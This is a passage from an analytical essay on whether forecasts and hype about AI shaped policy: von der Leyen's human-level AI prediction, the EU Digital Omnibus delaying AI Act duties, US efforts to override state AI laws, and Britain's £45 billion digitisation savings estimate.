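In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, gave a speech about the EU's next long-term budget. She said that when governments negotiated the current one, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission for the evidence. The sources included statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose companies all benefit when people expect rapid progress. In November dozens of scientists wrote to von der Leyen and asked her to retract the statement, objecting that she had presented companies' marketing as science.

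The forecast was inflated when she made it, because predictions by three executives with products to sell were not enough for the Commission to *expect* AI to approach human reasoning within a year. AI was improving quickly, and she could fairly have said that this might happen soon. She had a better source in the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls it the best summary of the evidence for policymakers, but points out that AI has no established body to work out what scientists agree on, as climate science does in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

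The scientists were right about the evidence, although AI's recent proofs in mathematics have made von der Leyen's forecast look better. Whether the proofs count as approaching human reasoning depends on what that means, which she didn't define.

She used the forecast to argue that the next budget should be flexible enough to respond to new technology. That argument holds whatever date the forecast gives, because the EU adopts its budgets for seven years at a time and nobody can say what AI will do in seven years. So the claim probably fails the third test, unless it also influenced what the Commission did next.

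### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Part of it would amend the AI Act, which imposes duties on "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check their data and let people oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

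The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It postponed most of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also made the law stricter in one respect by banning apps that create fake nude images of people, according to a July article in the National Law Review.

In *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* (2026), Ruschemeier, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, sees the influence of AI hype in the package. She argues that European politicians have come to equate AI with innovation and to see regulation as an obstacle to it. The idea of a race with America and China makes them hurry, although AI development has no finish line. They also depend on what technology companies tell them, because only a few companies can build the largest models and their research departments publish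 a great deal. She calls this "epistemic capture", meaning that the companies influence what regulators know as well as what they want.

Her best example is a proposed change to data protection law, in a separate part of the package. It would let developers use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to build and run AI systems under certain safeguards. Ruschemeier points out that a system for making deepfakes could benefit, while an ordinary algorithm in life-saving medical research would still need strict consent. The exception would depend on whether software counts as AI rather than on what it does, which is hard to justify unless one already believes that AI is special.

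Ruschemeier accepts that hype wasn't the only cause, and mentions geopolitics, new political majorities and the economy. Missing technical standards look like a better explanation for the postponement. The AI Act describes duties in general terms and leaves the details to standards. A company that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the law. Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to write the standards by 31 August 2025, but missed the deadline.

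The order of events fits this explanation. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesperson firmly ruled one out. By then von der Leyen had made her forecast, and talk about a race was common. The Commission changed its position after the standards deadline passed. Its November proposal tied the start of the duties to the standards being ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest start dates. Parliament and the member states later set fixed dates.

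Concern about Europe's economy also mattered. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had blamed complicated rules for some of Europe's weak growth. The Commission wanted to cut paperwork in many areas, including farming and company reporting, and said the digital package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. This effort to cut paperwork would have existed without AI. The Trump administration was also pressing Europe to relax its digital rules.

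Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises of artificial general intelligence make regulation seem obsolete. But if European lawmakers had thought regulation was obsolete, they would more likely have repealed the high-risk duties than postponed them and added a new ban. And a government that took von der Leyen's forecast literally would have had a reason to apply the duties sooner.

Companies gained from the postponement, but their claims didn't distort the law, because they were right that the standards weren't ready. That conclusion would change if companies had deliberately slowed the standards down, which someone could investigate using the committees' records.

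Hype may well have influenced the proposed exception for sensitive data. It probably had little to do with the decision to postpone, though it may have made a long delay easier to accept. Job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections. How much this harms them depends on how many systems treat people unfairly in that time and how many of those the protections would have corrected. Neither number is known.

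### Overriding American state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, said that 50 different sets of rules would hold back American companies and help China win the AI race.

Opponents also used predictions about powerful AI. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that June that the technology could change the world fundamentally within two years, so ten years was far too long to restrict the states. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill without noticing the clause, said that people had "no idea what AI will be capable of in the next 10 years".

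On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Many senators had ordinary reasons, such as wanting to let states protect children online or stop software from imitating musicians' voices. Given that margin, predictions of superintelligence are unlikely to have decided the vote.

An attempt to put a similar clause into the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that again described AI as a race. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so much of its effect depends on whether states fear being sued or losing money.

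The dispute was back in Congress by late 2026. In October The Next Web reported that Anthropic had been circulating a bill there that would set federal safety rules for AI and override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei had written in 2025 that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws, and had objected to removing state rules with nothing in their place, so the bill was not necessarily a reversal for him.

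The claim that China is a serious competitor is accurate, since its best open models are only some months behind the leading American ones. But supporters of overriding state AI laws also need to show that those laws would make America lose its lead, and there is much less evidence for that. California's 2025 law on advanced AI mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This takes staff time, but it is hard to see how it would set developers back several months. When Congress loosened antitrust law in 1984 because of foreign competition, it could at least point to money that American chipmakers had already lost.

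The executive order clearly relied on the idea of a race, so the claim passes the second test there. The third test is harder, because businesses usually prefer one national rule to 50 and had made the same complaint about state privacy laws without mentioning superintelligence. The administration also opposed regulation in general. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris told an AI summit that the United States wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Fifteen months later her successor, JD Vance, told another summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Bommasani uses the contrast to show how political these summits are. Both the government and the evidence about AI had changed between the two speeches.

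A forecast of superintelligence, even an inflated one, could push the law in either direction. A senator who believes it could vote to override state laws so that America builds it first, or vote to keep them because nothing else would protect people when it arrives. Showing a distortion would require finding lawmakers whose votes depended on the forecast. Congress had rejected the 2025 attempts, so the claims about a race had so far not led to a federal law overriding the states. The order may still have discouraged some states from writing new rules.

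### Britain's £45 billion

In July 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, estimated that AI could save public-sector workers in Britain about a fifth of their working time. Its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to classify which of nearly 20,000 work tasks in a database AI could help with. This method gives a quick first impression, but it mostly measures GPT-4's predictions about AI, because nobody observed workers such as tax officials or nurses trying to save the time.

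In January 2025 the government published its own, larger claim that fully digitising public services could produce savings and productivity benefits worth £45 billion a year. Most of this would come from simplifying and automating routine work, and the rest from moving services online and reducing fraud. Ministers often mentioned the figure when they talked about AI, although it also included gains from simpler changes, such as replacing paper forms with websites. The figure was also an estimate of the potential benefits of full digitisation, rather than of savings that departments had planned.

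Evidence from actual use came later. In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and on average they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial with programmers showed. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial and published the results in September 2025. Staff were quicker at some writing tasks, but slower and less accurate when they analysed data in spreadsheets. The department found no evidence that the time saved had raised its productivity.

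Even if the 26-minute time saving is real, it is only about 6 percent of a working day. It saves money only if managers reorganise the work so that 94 people can do what 100 did before. Otherwise people may use the time to do their jobs better, which is useful but doesn't reduce the budget.

The £45 billion figure became part of the case for digital reform, but the government didn't include it in its spending plans. In June 2025 it set departments a target of nearly £14 billion a year in efficiencies by 2028–29 from all sources, including cheaper purchasing and fewer offices. It had also told them to cut their administrative budgets. Debt was high and the government had promised to limit borrowing, so ministers would have demanded savings whatever they believed about AI. The AI estimates probably made the cuts look less painful than they were likely to be.

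If the promised savings don't appear, departments will have to cut services or ask the Treasury for more money. Auditors could measure that cost if each department records now how much of its savings target it expects AI to deliver.
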